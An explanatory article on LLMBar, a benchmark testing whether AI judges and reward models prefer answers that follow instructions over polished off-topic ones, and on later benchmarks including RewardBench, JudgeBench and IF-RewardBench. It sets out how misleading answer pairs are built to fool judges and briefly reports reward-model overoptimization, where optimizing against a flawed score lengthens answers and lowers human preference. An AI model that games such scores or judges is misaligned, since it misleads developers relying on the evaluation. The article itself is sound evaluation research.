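# How LLMBar, by Zhiyuan Zeng and co-authors, shaped the testing of AI judges and reward models

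## What LLMBar tests and what its authors concluded

LLMBar is a test set for language models that act as judges of other models' answers. It holds 419 instructions with two answers each, and the judge has to pick the answer that follows the instruction. The other answer strays from it, often while looking more polished. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built the set to find out whether judges reward an answer for doing what the instruction asked or merely for its tone, length and formatting.

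LLMBar grew out of an internship at Princeton by Zhiyuan Zeng, then at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His co-authors were Jiatong Yu, Tianyu Gao, Tanya Goyal and Danqi Chen at Princeton and Yu Meng at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They released the first version in October 2023 and published the final version at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Why judges need a test of their own

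Most requests to a chat assistant, such as writing a travel blog post, have no reference answer that a program could check the response against. People can compare two responses, but this takes time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had strong language models make the comparisons instead, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, put the cost of using language models at $12 per thousand comparisons, against $300 for crowdworkers. An LLM judge is a model together with its prompt, so one model with two different prompts makes two judges. *FairJudge* (2026) notes that developers now use LLM judges both to rank models and to produce preference data for training.

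A reward model does a related job during training. In the procedure that Dubois and colleagues describe, a model writes two answers to an instruction and a person marks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many such pairs until it gives the marked answer the higher score. They can use it to adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher, or have the chat model write many answers (up to 1,024 in AlpacaFarm) and keep the one that scores highest. An LLM judge usually sees both answers side by side, whereas a reward model scores each one alone, as *JudgeBench* (2024), a later test of judges, also notes.

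Errors in a reward model matter because training optimizes for the model's score, errors included. Dubois and colleagues found that as the reward score rose, human raters preferred the answers more up to a point, then less. Answers also got longer. Picking the best of 16 by reward score raised the average length from 278 characters to 570.

The best-documented weakness of AI judges is position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of the order in which the two appear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare two models' answers to 80 questions, then swapped the order. The two verdicts conflicted on 66 questions, and on 37 when GPT-4 was the judge. Some newer judges still have this bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 17, which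 could be due to chance. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the bias worse in models under 32 billion parameters and nearly gone when a model reasons at length before answering.

Length also misleads judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that each contained a list and padded them by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

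### The objection to earlier test sets

To choose between AI judges, a developer needs a meta-evaluation benchmark, which tests whether a judge picks the answer known to be better in each pair. Several existed by the autumn of 2023, but Zeng and colleagues objected that the human labels in them were partly a matter of taste. One AlpacaFarm item asks for a single question with a yes-or-no answer. One response asks whether the reader had lunch today, and the other asks whether the reader attended the meeting. The dataset labels the lunch question as better, though a judge could prefer the other without being wrong. As evidence that such items were common, Zeng and colleagues cited human agreement rates of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues, compared with the 50% they assumed for random guessing.

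Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 66% in AlpacaFarm compares one annotator with the majority vote of three others. The 63% in MT-Bench counts ties as a possible verdict, so random guessing would give 33%, not 50%. With ties left out, Zheng and colleagues report 81% agreement between humans, which is the fairer comparison with LLMBar's 94%. The objection still holds in a milder form, since people who both had a preference disagreed on about one pair in five.

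### How the authors built the pairs

Each LLMBar item is a tuple (I, O1, O2, p), where I is the instruction, O1 and O2 are the two answers, and p is 1 or 2, indicating which answer is objectively better. The better answer is the chosen answer, and the other is the rejected answer.

The Natural set has 100 items. The authors drew pairs at random from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², a collection of 15 older preference datasets, then read every pair and discarded or rewrote those without an objective winner. For example, one item asked for an inverted version of "The trees were covered with snow". The authors reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, saw that neither answer now complied, and wrote a new chosen answer, "Covered with snow were the trees."

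The Adversarial set has 319 items, which the authors made to mislead judges, starting from instructions in three public datasets (Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT). Its largest subset, Neighbor, has 134. For an instruction I in a dataset D, the authors look up a second instruction I′ in the same dataset:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and ε is a cutoff. The formula selects the instruction most similar to I among those different enough to need another answer. A weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, then answers I, and its output becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is the dataset's own answer to I′, which comes from a stronger writer: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for Alpaca, people for OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT for ShareGPT. The rejected answer therefore tends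 to be better written, but it responds to I′ rather than I.

For GPTInst (92 items), GPT-4 writes the neighboring instruction and ChatGPT answers it. For example, when the original instruction is about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", ChatGPT fluently explains "bigger fish to fry" instead. The authors noticed that GPT-4 mostly swapped one phrase for a related one, which makes this subset less varied than Neighbor.

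GPTOut (47 items) uses no second instruction. GPT-4 had to write an answer that seemed helpful but wasn't, and it usually failed, producing either a correct answer or an obviously bad one. Some of the items that were kept are debatable. In one, the instruction is to make up a nickname. The rejected answer offers "Nickname", while the chosen answer offers no nickname and asks for an interesting fact about the user.

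The authors wrote the last subset, Manual (46 items), by hand. One item asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen answer is one line about an independence referendum, and the rejected one is a paragraph of background on Catalonia that never mentions the vote.

The authors then applied adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that a particular model gets wrong. Four judges built on ChatGPT compared the answers in each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts. The authors dropped the pair if five or more verdicts favored the intended answer. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected them where necessary.

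In one example from Neighbor, the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and the retrieved neighbor asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA-7B answered the first with "144". The dataset's answer to the second explains the method in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s². The authors noticed that 144 is wrong only after the pair had passed the filter, and they changed it to 96. A judge must now prefer "96" alone to a clear explanation that never gives the number. The corrected item is fair, but the ChatGPT judges had voted on the version with the wrong answer, for which it was quite reasonable to prefer the formula.

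### The results in 2023

Zeng and colleagues ran every judge twice on each pair of answers, once in each order, and averaged the two accuracy scores. Guessing gives 50%, and so does always picking the answer shown first.

They also varied the prompt. The plain prompt asks for the better answer without an explanation. "Rules" adds general guidance to prioritize whether an answer carries out the instruction, penalize answers that contain more or less than it asks for, and ignore the order in which the answers appear. With "Metrics", the model first writes up to three questions that a good answer to this particular instruction should satisfy. With "Reference", it first writes its own answer and then uses it to compare the two candidates. The last column of the table combines all three.

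| Judge or reward model | Natural, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% | 38.9% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human data | 70.0% | 38.0% | – |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, LLM data | 68.0% | 31.1% | – |
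| SteamSHP preference model | 63.5% | 31.1% | – |

Five conclusions came out of these experiments.

1. Weaker judges score near or below chance on the Adversarial set. ChatGPT with the plain prompt got 17.9% on Neighbor, so it picked the rejected answer more than four times in five. Falcon's scores near 50% have a duller cause. When it had to explain itself first, it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 12% of pairs, which means that position decided nearly everything.

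2. The best GPT-4 judge reaches 82.8% on the Adversarial set, against 95% agreement between human experts. On the Natural set the same judge scored 96%, so the shortfall is specific to answers made to mislead.

3. Prompts matter. GPT-4 rises from 73.1% to 82.8% with rules, self-generated metrics and a reference answer. Most of that comes from the rules, which alone bring it to 80.8%. Since the rules come close to spelling out the standard behind the labels, part of what the plain prompt measured was probably whether GPT-4 guessed which standard applied. On GPTOut the combined prompt did slightly worse than the plain one, by two pairs.

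4. Asking for reasoning first does not help. With the rules in place, a request for a brief explanation before the verdict lowered GPT-4 from 80.8% to 76.6% and PaLM2 from 65.2% to 55.1%. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gained two or three points but stayed far below chance. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often leaned even harder toward the polished answer. A staged discussion between several judges with different roles did no better, at 78.9% for GPT-4.

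5. Reward models fail, at 31% to 38% on the Adversarial set. The authors tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm and one preference model, SteamSHP, which compares two answers directly. Three small models are thin support for a general claim, and RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models, later ran many more on the same pairs.

The Adversarial averages give each subset equal weight, so the 46 Manual pairs count as much as the 134 Neighbor pairs. If every pair counts equally, GPT-4 rises from 71.2% to 84.5%, a gain of 13 points instead of 10.

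The "Swap" strategy reduced GPT-4's position bias but barely changed its accuracy. In this strategy, the judge reasons about the pair in both orders and, if its verdicts conflict, reviews the two arguments before deciding. On the Adversarial set, this raised GPT-4's consistency across orders from 91% to 96%, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

Zeng and colleagues also ran ChatGPT, LLaMA-2, PaLM2 and GPT-4, each with the plain and the combined prompt, on three older test sets (MT-Bench, LLMEval² and the 80 comparisons from Wang and colleagues). The judges' accuracies were close together on these sets, which Zeng and colleagues took as evidence that LLMBar is the better tool for choosing a judge. That seems right for judging instruction following, though a set built from one judge's mistakes is bound to separate judges more than a random sample does.

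An appendix reports results on small extra sets outside the 419. On instructions with a lexical constraint, such as an exact word count or a forbidden letter, better prompts hardly helped, and GPT-4's best score was 55.6%. On two-digit addition in base 9, GPT-4 scored 21.3% with the rules alone and 93.5% with the combined prompt.

### Limits of the evidence

The filter handicaps ChatGPT, as the authors acknowledge. Before the test began, it removed any pair that the four ChatGPT judges mostly got right, which almost guaranteed ChatGPT a score below 50%. LLaMA-2 is better evidence for the first conclusion because it played no part in the filtering and did about as badly.

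GPT-4 may have an advantage on GPTOut because it wrote the rejected answers there. Zeng and co-authors did not examine this. GPT-4 could instead be at a disadvantage if it favors its own writing, and its combined-prompt score was lowest on this subset (72.3%).

LLMBar is also limited in scope. It covers single exchanges, not conversations, and the authors concede that its instructions could be more diverse. It leaves out other qualities that a judge should weigh, such as factual accuracy and freedom from toxic content.

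The human figure comes from 80 items. Two authors who had not curated the set labeled each one, and they agreed on 18 of 20 Natural items and 57 of 60 Adversarial items. With samples this small, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 70% to 97% for the Natural set and 86% to 98% for the Adversarial set. Agreement between two people is also a different measure from accuracy against a label. If two people each match the label 97.4% of the time and err independently, they agree with each other 95% of the time, so human accuracy could be higher than the agreement figure. If they tend to make the same mistakes, it could be lower. The 12-point gap between GPT-4 and humans is therefore approximate, and GPT-4's 96% on the Natural set, compared with 90% human agreement, does not show that it judges better than people.

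The subsets are small too. For a judge with 80% accuracy on the 46 Manual items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 46), or about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends roughly 12 points on either side. On all 319 Adversarial items, the standard error falls to a little over 2 points. A 40-point gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT is too large for sampling error to explain at either size, but a difference of a few points between two prompts on a single subset may come from only two or three pairs.

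## Reward-model benchmarks built on LLMBar

Reward models were tested much more broadly on LLMBar after March 2024, when a team led by the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench, a benchmark and public leaderboard that includes all 419 LLMBar pairs. By October 2024, the leaderboard listed more than 140 models, each with an LLMBar score.

### How much LLMBar counts

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) give a reward model an instruction and two answers, which it scores separately. The model gets the pair right if it gives a higher score to the answer labelled as better, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy. The pairs fall into four categories: Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Chat Hard consists of LLMBar's 419 pairs and 37 pairs from MT-Bench whose answers had similar ratings. LLMBar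 makes up 92% of Chat Hard but 14% of all 2,985 pairs.

Its share of the final score is larger. The leaderboard averages over the pairs within a category and then gives the four categories equal weight, so LLMBar's share is

(419 / 456) × (1 / 4) ≈ 0.23

A model that gains ten points on LLMBar gains 2.3 points on the overall score. One LLMBar pair counts about as much as four coding pairs, because the 984 coding pairs together make up only half of the Reasoning score. The paper itself adds a fifth category, made up of older preference test sets, at half weight, which lowers LLMBar's share of the overall score to about 20%.

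The best model in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, shows how the average works. Its Chat Hard score of 76.8% follows from its accuracy on each subset and the number of pairs in it:

(37 × 86.5 + 100 × 93.0 + 134 × 67.9 + 92 × 77.2 + 47 × 66.0 + 46 × 69.6) / 456 ≈ 76.8

The terms are, in order, MT-Bench, Natural, Neighbor, GPTInst, GPTOut and Manual. ArmoRM got 350 of the 456 pairs right, or 76.8%. LLMBar supplies 419 of those pairs, so a Chat Hard score is very nearly an LLMBar score. ArmoRM got 318 of the LLMBar pairs right, or 75.9%. Neighbor has the most weight in Chat Hard, with 29% of the pairs. Zeng and colleagues weighted their averages differently, so those averages don't compare directly with Chat Hard scores.

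Lambert and colleagues describe the Adversarial pairs as two answers in a similar style, for example from the same version of GPT-4, on slightly different subjects. That is wrong for Neighbor, where the rejected answers came from stronger writers than the chosen ones. The paper's introduction is more accurate, since it mentions rejected answers that look good on the surface but address the wrong prompt. If the styles matched, a low score would mean that a model can't tell the two subjects apart, but on Neighbor it may just as well mean that the model can tell them apart and gives more credit for good writing.

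### How quickly the scores rose

RewardBench's initial results supported the 2023 conclusion that reward models fail on such pairs. About 35 of the roughly 80 models in the paper scored below 50% on Chat Hard, including a few prompted chat models. The larger of two SteamSHP models scored 85.5% on the ordinary Chat pairs but averaged 28% on the four Adversarial subsets, close to the 31% that Zeng and colleagues had reported for SteamSHP.

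Newer models did much better. The table includes three models from Lambert and colleagues and two from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA paper by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024). Its last column weights the four Adversarial subsets equally, as Zeng and colleagues did.

| Reward model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 65.0% | 21.6% | 27.2% | 36.2% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
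| Starling-RM-34B | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| NVIDIA's model (70B) | 95.0% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 72.3% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 96.0% | 89.6% | 97.8% | 91.5% | 78.3% | 89.3% |

None of the three small reward models tested in October 2023 averaged more than 38%. By October 1, 2024, Skywork's model scored 89%, above the 83% of the best GPT-4 judge in the original experiment. The original conclusion about reward models fairly described the three tested, but it did not reveal a limit of reward modeling.

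Better training data seems to explain much of the rise. Wang and colleagues cite earlier NVIDIA experiments in which Llama-3-70B models scored 60% or lower on Chat Hard when trained on any of three older preference datasets. The same base model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, whose human ratings were collected more carefully.

Skywork's model was weakest on the handwritten Manual subset. Developers can prompt a language model to mass-produce training pairs that resemble those in GPTInst or GPTOut, but the Manual pairs follow no such formula. The model may therefore have learned to recognize formulaic pairs better than it learned to judge instruction-following, but this is weak evidence because Manual has only 46 pairs.

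### A high score for the wrong reason

Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, scored 75.4% on RewardBench's Neighbor subset, while GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge, scored 53.0%. The small model also beat Claude 3 Opus on Chat Hard as a whole, 62.9% to 60.3%. But it scored only 35.5% on the ordinary Chat pairs, so it would still be a poor choice of judge.

Part of the background is how RewardBench gets a score out of a chat model like this one. Qwen's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The trained model π still implies a reward for an answer y to a prompt x, relative to the reference model π_ref against which it was trained:

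r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here β is a constant. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. An answer scores well if DPO training made it more probable.

Lambert and colleagues note that Qwen's chat models do well on Chat Hard despite low overall scores. They attribute the models' uneven improvement with size to trouble generalizing to unfamiliar data. Their detailed results suggest a more specific explanation for the Neighbor score, though this is an inference. The easiest Chat subset pairs answers from GPT-4-turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, and Qwen1.5-0.5B prefers GPT-4-turbo's answer only 9% of the time. On a subset whose chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, it scores 65.3%. It seems to favor short, plain answers, or at least the kind that weak models write. Alpaca 7B is an instruction-tuned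 LLaMA-7B, and so is the model that wrote Neighbor's chosen answers. The preference that lowers the Chat score would therefore produce correct verdicts on Neighbor. On the Natural set, where the better answer isn't distinguished by this style, the model scores 58%.

The scoring method probably contributes. When Lambert and colleagues scored answers by π(y | x) alone, without the reference model, the Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters lost about 30 points on Chat Hard and gained 25 to 36 on Chat. Their high scores on LLMBar's pairs thus depend heavily on the comparison with the reference model. The experiment did not include the 0.5B model, but that model also scored low on Chat and high on Neighbor.

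The Neighbor subset was meant to catch judges that wrongly favor polished answers. A judge that favors less polished answers can score well on it without using the instruction, so a high Neighbor score is weak evidence that a model can judge instruction-following unless the model also does well on Natural or Chat.

### NVIDIA's explanation for its own deficit

NVIDIA's reward model led RewardBench in October 2024 with 94.1% to Skywork's 93.8%, but it trailed on the Chat Hard category, 85.7% to 91.4%. Wang and colleagues broke the category into its subsets to find out why. Their model came within 2.2 points of Skywork's on Natural, Neighbor and Manual, but it was 10.8 points behind on each of GPTInst and the MT-Bench pairs, and 19.2 behind on GPTOut.

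NVIDIA's researchers explained that Natural, Neighbor and Manual have human labels, while the other three subsets treat GPT-4's judgments as correct. Skywork's training data included OffsetBias, a dataset for reducing the biases of AI judges, which GPT-4 had labeled. The researchers suggested that Skywork's model had therefore learned to predict GPT-4's judgments, and concluded that the two models were otherwise about equal. Because this conclusion favors NVIDIA, there is reason to check it.

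The gap is ten pairs on GPTInst and nine on GPTOut, both too large to be explained by chance. The four-pair gap on MT-Bench could be chance, and each of the other subsets differs by a single pair. Because Chat Hard pairs are weighted so heavily, the 19 pairs from GPTInst and GPTOut lower the overall score of NVIDIA's model by a full point.

The description of the labels is right for MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated the answers, but wrong for LLMBar. GPT-4 helped to write GPTInst and GPTOut, but Zeng and co-authors decided which answer should win. In RewardBench, GPT-4-turbo agreed with only 80.4% of the labels on GPTInst and 74.5% on GPTOut, which would be odd if GPT-4 had set them. Preferring GPT-4's prose wouldn't help a judge on GPTOut either, because GPT-4 wrote the answers that the judge has to reject. Wang and colleagues also describe Chat Hard as a choice between a good answer and a great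 one. That fits the MT-Bench pairs, but in most of LLMBar one of the answers doesn't do what the instruction asked.

A weaker version of the argument remains plausible. Training data that GPT-4 wrote or labeled could help a model recognize the kind of bad answer that GPT-4 produces on request, no matter who labeled the test pairs. Alternatively, Skywork's training data, perhaps the OffsetBias part, may have contained off-topic answers made by a recipe like LLMBar's, which would have given Skywork's model practice at this particular test. Both explanations could be true, because a developer following such a recipe might well use GPT-4 to write the answers. Experiments published with RewardBench's successor help to distinguish between the two.

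### Saturation and a successor

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. (This Zeng is Jiaqi Zeng of NVIDIA, not LLMBar's Zhiyuan Zeng.) Top scores had passed 95%, which left little room to tell good models apart. They also objected that the chosen and rejected answers to the math problems presented their results in different formats, so a model could pick the right one without checking the math. They repeated the complaint about GPT-4 labels, citing NVIDIA's 2024 paper and adding no new evidence. For their own evaluation, they switched to JudgeBench and to RM-Bench, a harder benchmark with similar categories.

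The Allen Institute released a replacement for RewardBench, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The two benchmarks also agree less closely on models from outside developers than on models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Malik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers had been tuning to the old leaderboard. Such tuning may explain some of the rise in scores on LLMBar's pairs.

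Malik and colleagues' benchmark uses LLMBar's method but none of its pairs. Focus, one of the benchmark's six equally weighted categories, has 495 prompts and tests whether a reward model can spot an off-topic answer. Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly change each user's prompt, and used answers to the changed versions as the three rejected answers. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers cover its effect on international relations, its environmental impact and the shift in American public opinion.

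Focus uses GPTInst's method on a larger scale, with two differences that make it easier. First, all the answers come from the same pool of eight models, so the off-topic ones have no built-in advantage in polish. Lambert and colleagues described LLMBar's answers as similar in style and slightly different in subject, which fits Focus much better. Second, Focus had no adversarial filtering. Its quality control was also lighter. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method worked but did not check every item, so some of the 495 labels could be wrong, for instance where a rewritten prompt still calls for much the same answer.

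Reward models were already scoring close to the maximum on Focus when it appeared. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a specialized model with eight billion parameters, scored 98.4%, and 17 of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list scored above 90%. General-purpose models prompted as judges mostly did worse, with 86.2% for Claude Opus 4 and 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two years earlier, in 2023, GPT-4 had been far ahead of every reward model on LLMBar, whose pairs were built by much the same method.

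The Precise Instruction Following category adds a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u, and a program checks which of the four answers obeys it. The same Skywork model scored 66.3% in this category, the best result in the list. Such constraints had also been hard for GPT-4 in the original LLMBar experiments.

### What the Skywork data teaches

To study the effect of training data, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base models on two collections of comparisons. Skywork's had 80,000, selected from existing datasets, and the Allen Institute's own Tulu collection had 270,000, judged by GPT-4o. Reward models trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 93.7% on Focus with the Skywork data and 71.3% with the Tulu data. For all five base models trained on both collections, the Skywork data led to Focus scores 7 to 22 points higher, but lower scores on factual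 accuracy.

These results count against NVIDIA's explanation, because if labels from a GPT-4 model were enough to produce the advantage, the Tulu data should have produced it too. More likely, something in Skywork's collection specifically trains a model to reject off-topic answers. The inference is weaker because NVIDIA's model nearly matched Skywork's on Neighbor, which also consists of off-topic answers. For it to hold, the training examples would have to resemble the pairs that GPT-4 helped to write more than those that Zeng and co-authors retrieved from existing datasets. Retraining Skywork's model without OffsetBias, and then without any off-topic pairs, would test this directly.

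It is less clear that skill at Focus makes a reward model more useful. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests of math, coding, factual recall and general chat. The quality of a model's picks correlated strongly with its average score on RewardBench 2 (0.87), but less strongly with its Focus score. They suggest that the tests don't require the skill that Focus measures. That is plausible, because 16 answers to the same clear question will rarely include one about something else.

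The reward model that scored 93.7% on Focus picked answers that averaged 50.0% on the downstream tests. Another model, trained from the same base but on the Tulu data, picked answers that averaged 53.6%, although its overall RewardBench 2 score was lower (60.0% against 66.7%). A developer who chose between them by Focus or overall score would have chosen the one that did worse on the downstream tests.

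### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use both benchmarks. In *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026), Yue, Wu and colleagues ran several newer judges on them. They set aside 100 cases per category to develop their method, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the leaderboards'. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.6% on Focus and 80.1% on Chat Hard, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% and 64.6%. Both scored below the best specialized reward models of 2024 and 2025, but the main experiments included none of the leading commercial models.

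Yue and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a language model analyze the 100 cases and write a reusable judging guide for each category. With these guides, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores rose to 92.3% on Focus and 87.6% on Chat Hard.

Yue and colleagues also tried writing new criteria for each prompt, which resembles the "Metrics" strategy from the original LLMBar experiments. When Qwen3-8B used criteria from a model trained to write them, its Chat Hard score rose from 64.6% to 72.9%, but its Safety score fell from 86.4% to 68.1%. They attribute such failures mainly to writing the criteria from the prompt alone, before the model has seen the answers. This matters less on LLMBar's pairs, because the prompt already contains most of what a judge needs to know.

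## Later judge benchmarks and studies of judge bias

Some later benchmarks and bias studies only cite LLMBar in passing, while others run judges on its pairs, and one also reuses its method for making misleading answers. The two most relevant new benchmarks, JudgeBench and IF-RewardBench, kept the idea of an objectively better answer but dropped the use of bad answers designed to look good.

### JudgeBench and the turn to correctness

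Sijun Tan and colleagues, at Berkeley and Washington University in St. Louis, released *JudgeBench* in October 2024. They credit LLMBar with a similar intuition, that a judge's verdict should rest on something more objective than taste. They say a judge should look first at instruction following, then at factual and logical correctness, and last at style. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", a judge should therefore prefer "Barcelona" to the true but irrelevant "1+1=2", because "Barcelona" is at least an attempt to answer the question.

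LLMBar mostly tests whether a judge prefers an answer that follows the instruction over one with better style. Tan and colleagues considered instruction following comparatively easy to judge and tested correctness instead. Crowdworkers can't reliably check a difficult proof or program in the time they have, so they may choose whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. Tan and colleagues' benchmark does not test whether judges rank instruction following above correctness, because a correct answer to an exam question also follows the instruction.

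To build the pairs, Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. A program graded the answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded them again to catch any that the program had failed only for their formatting. Tan and colleagues kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also have trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding.

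GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so they look much alike. The correct answers average 562 tokens (word fragments) and the incorrect ones 561. A preference for polished writing, which lowers a judge's score on LLMBar's Neighbor subset, should make little difference here, and the judge has to work out which answer is correct. Models judged the pairs about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. A low score therefore probably reflects weak knowledge or reasoning more than a bias toward polished writing.

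Building the pairs from GPT-4o's answers puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, much as adversarial filtering disadvantaged ChatGPT in LLMBar. Tan and colleagues checked this by building 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

### What a guesser would score

Tan and colleagues also ran five models on several older test sets. On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 64% and Claude 3 Haiku lowest at 33%, a gap of 31 points. The gap on LLMBar's Adversarial set was 33 points, so the two benchmarks separated these models about equally well. JudgeBench was harder, with the lowest top score of all the sets compared.

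These figures use a stricter scoring rule than the original LLMBar experiments. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer twice, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that picks a different answer when the order is reversed gets no credit, whereas Zeng and colleagues gave it half credit.

The rule matters for how to read the paper, which describes GPT-4o as "just slightly better than random guessing" and puts the guessing baseline at 50%. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a lower baseline. A judge that flips a coin for every verdict is right in both orders with probability

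1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Allowing ties raises a random guesser's expected score only a little. If it calls a tie with probability t and picks each answer with probability p = (1 − t)/2, its expected score is p² + 2pt, which never exceeds 1/3. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt is therefore about twice the 25% expected from coin flips. The 50% baseline is right for a judge that guesses but keeps the same choice when the order changes. Reward models also keep the same choice, because they score each answer separately.

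Two of the paper's conclusions look different with the corrected baseline. JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% is about what coin flips would score, and Auto-J's 36.6% is higher than any guessing strategy would average, although Tan and colleagues report that most judges fine-tuned for the task fall well below random. Skywork's 8B judge, which never outputs a tie, scored 53.4% and gave contradictory verdicts on 18.9% of pairs. With half credit for contradictions, as in the LLMBar experiments, it would have scored 53.4 + 18.9/2, or about 63%.

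Skywork's 27B reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, and the paper also concludes from this that reward models match much more powerful LLM judges. But guessing would have given the reward model 50% and Claude no more than a third. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

Models trained to reason at length soon did much better. Tan and colleagues later added OpenAI's o3-mini to the paper, and it scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. At high effort it got all 42 coding pairs right but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, where longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Models have improved a great deal since o3-mini, so the best judges could probably now score well above 80.9%.

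*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) nevertheless calls JudgeBench highly challenging and quotes scores of about 64% for GPT-4o and the top reward models. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) still uses JudgeBench as one of its eight test sets. The 90 math and 73 coding pairs it uses match the combined totals of JudgeBench's GPT-4o and Claude versions.

### IF-RewardBench returns to instruction following

In March 2026, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) returned to LLMBar's subject, judging how well responses follow instructions. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, published it that July at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

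Wen and colleagues had three complaints about existing tests of instruction following. Most contain only single requests, often with constraints that a program can check, and leave out conversations and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). They require a judge only to pick the best answer, although training often requires a ranking of several. And many rely on labels from models or scripts that no person has verified. Wen and colleagues include LLMBar in their comparison, but its labels come from people, so only the first two complaints apply to it.

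IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions, each with a checklist of constraints and about seven answers, all from the same model. Human annotators, or scripts where a source dataset supplied them, decided whether each answer met each constraint. Answer v ranks above answer u only if

j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k, and j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one

where j is 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Two answers that fail different constraints have no ranking, which spares the annotators from deciding which failure is worse. LLMBar has one comparison per instruction, while this method yields about eleven.

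IF-RewardBench's annotators then removed any comparison in which the answers differed greatly in style or the worse answer was better written. Zeng and colleagues had deliberately sought such pairs for LLMBar. IF-RewardBench therefore tests whether a judge can detect a missed constraint, but it barely tests whether good writing affects the judge's verdict.

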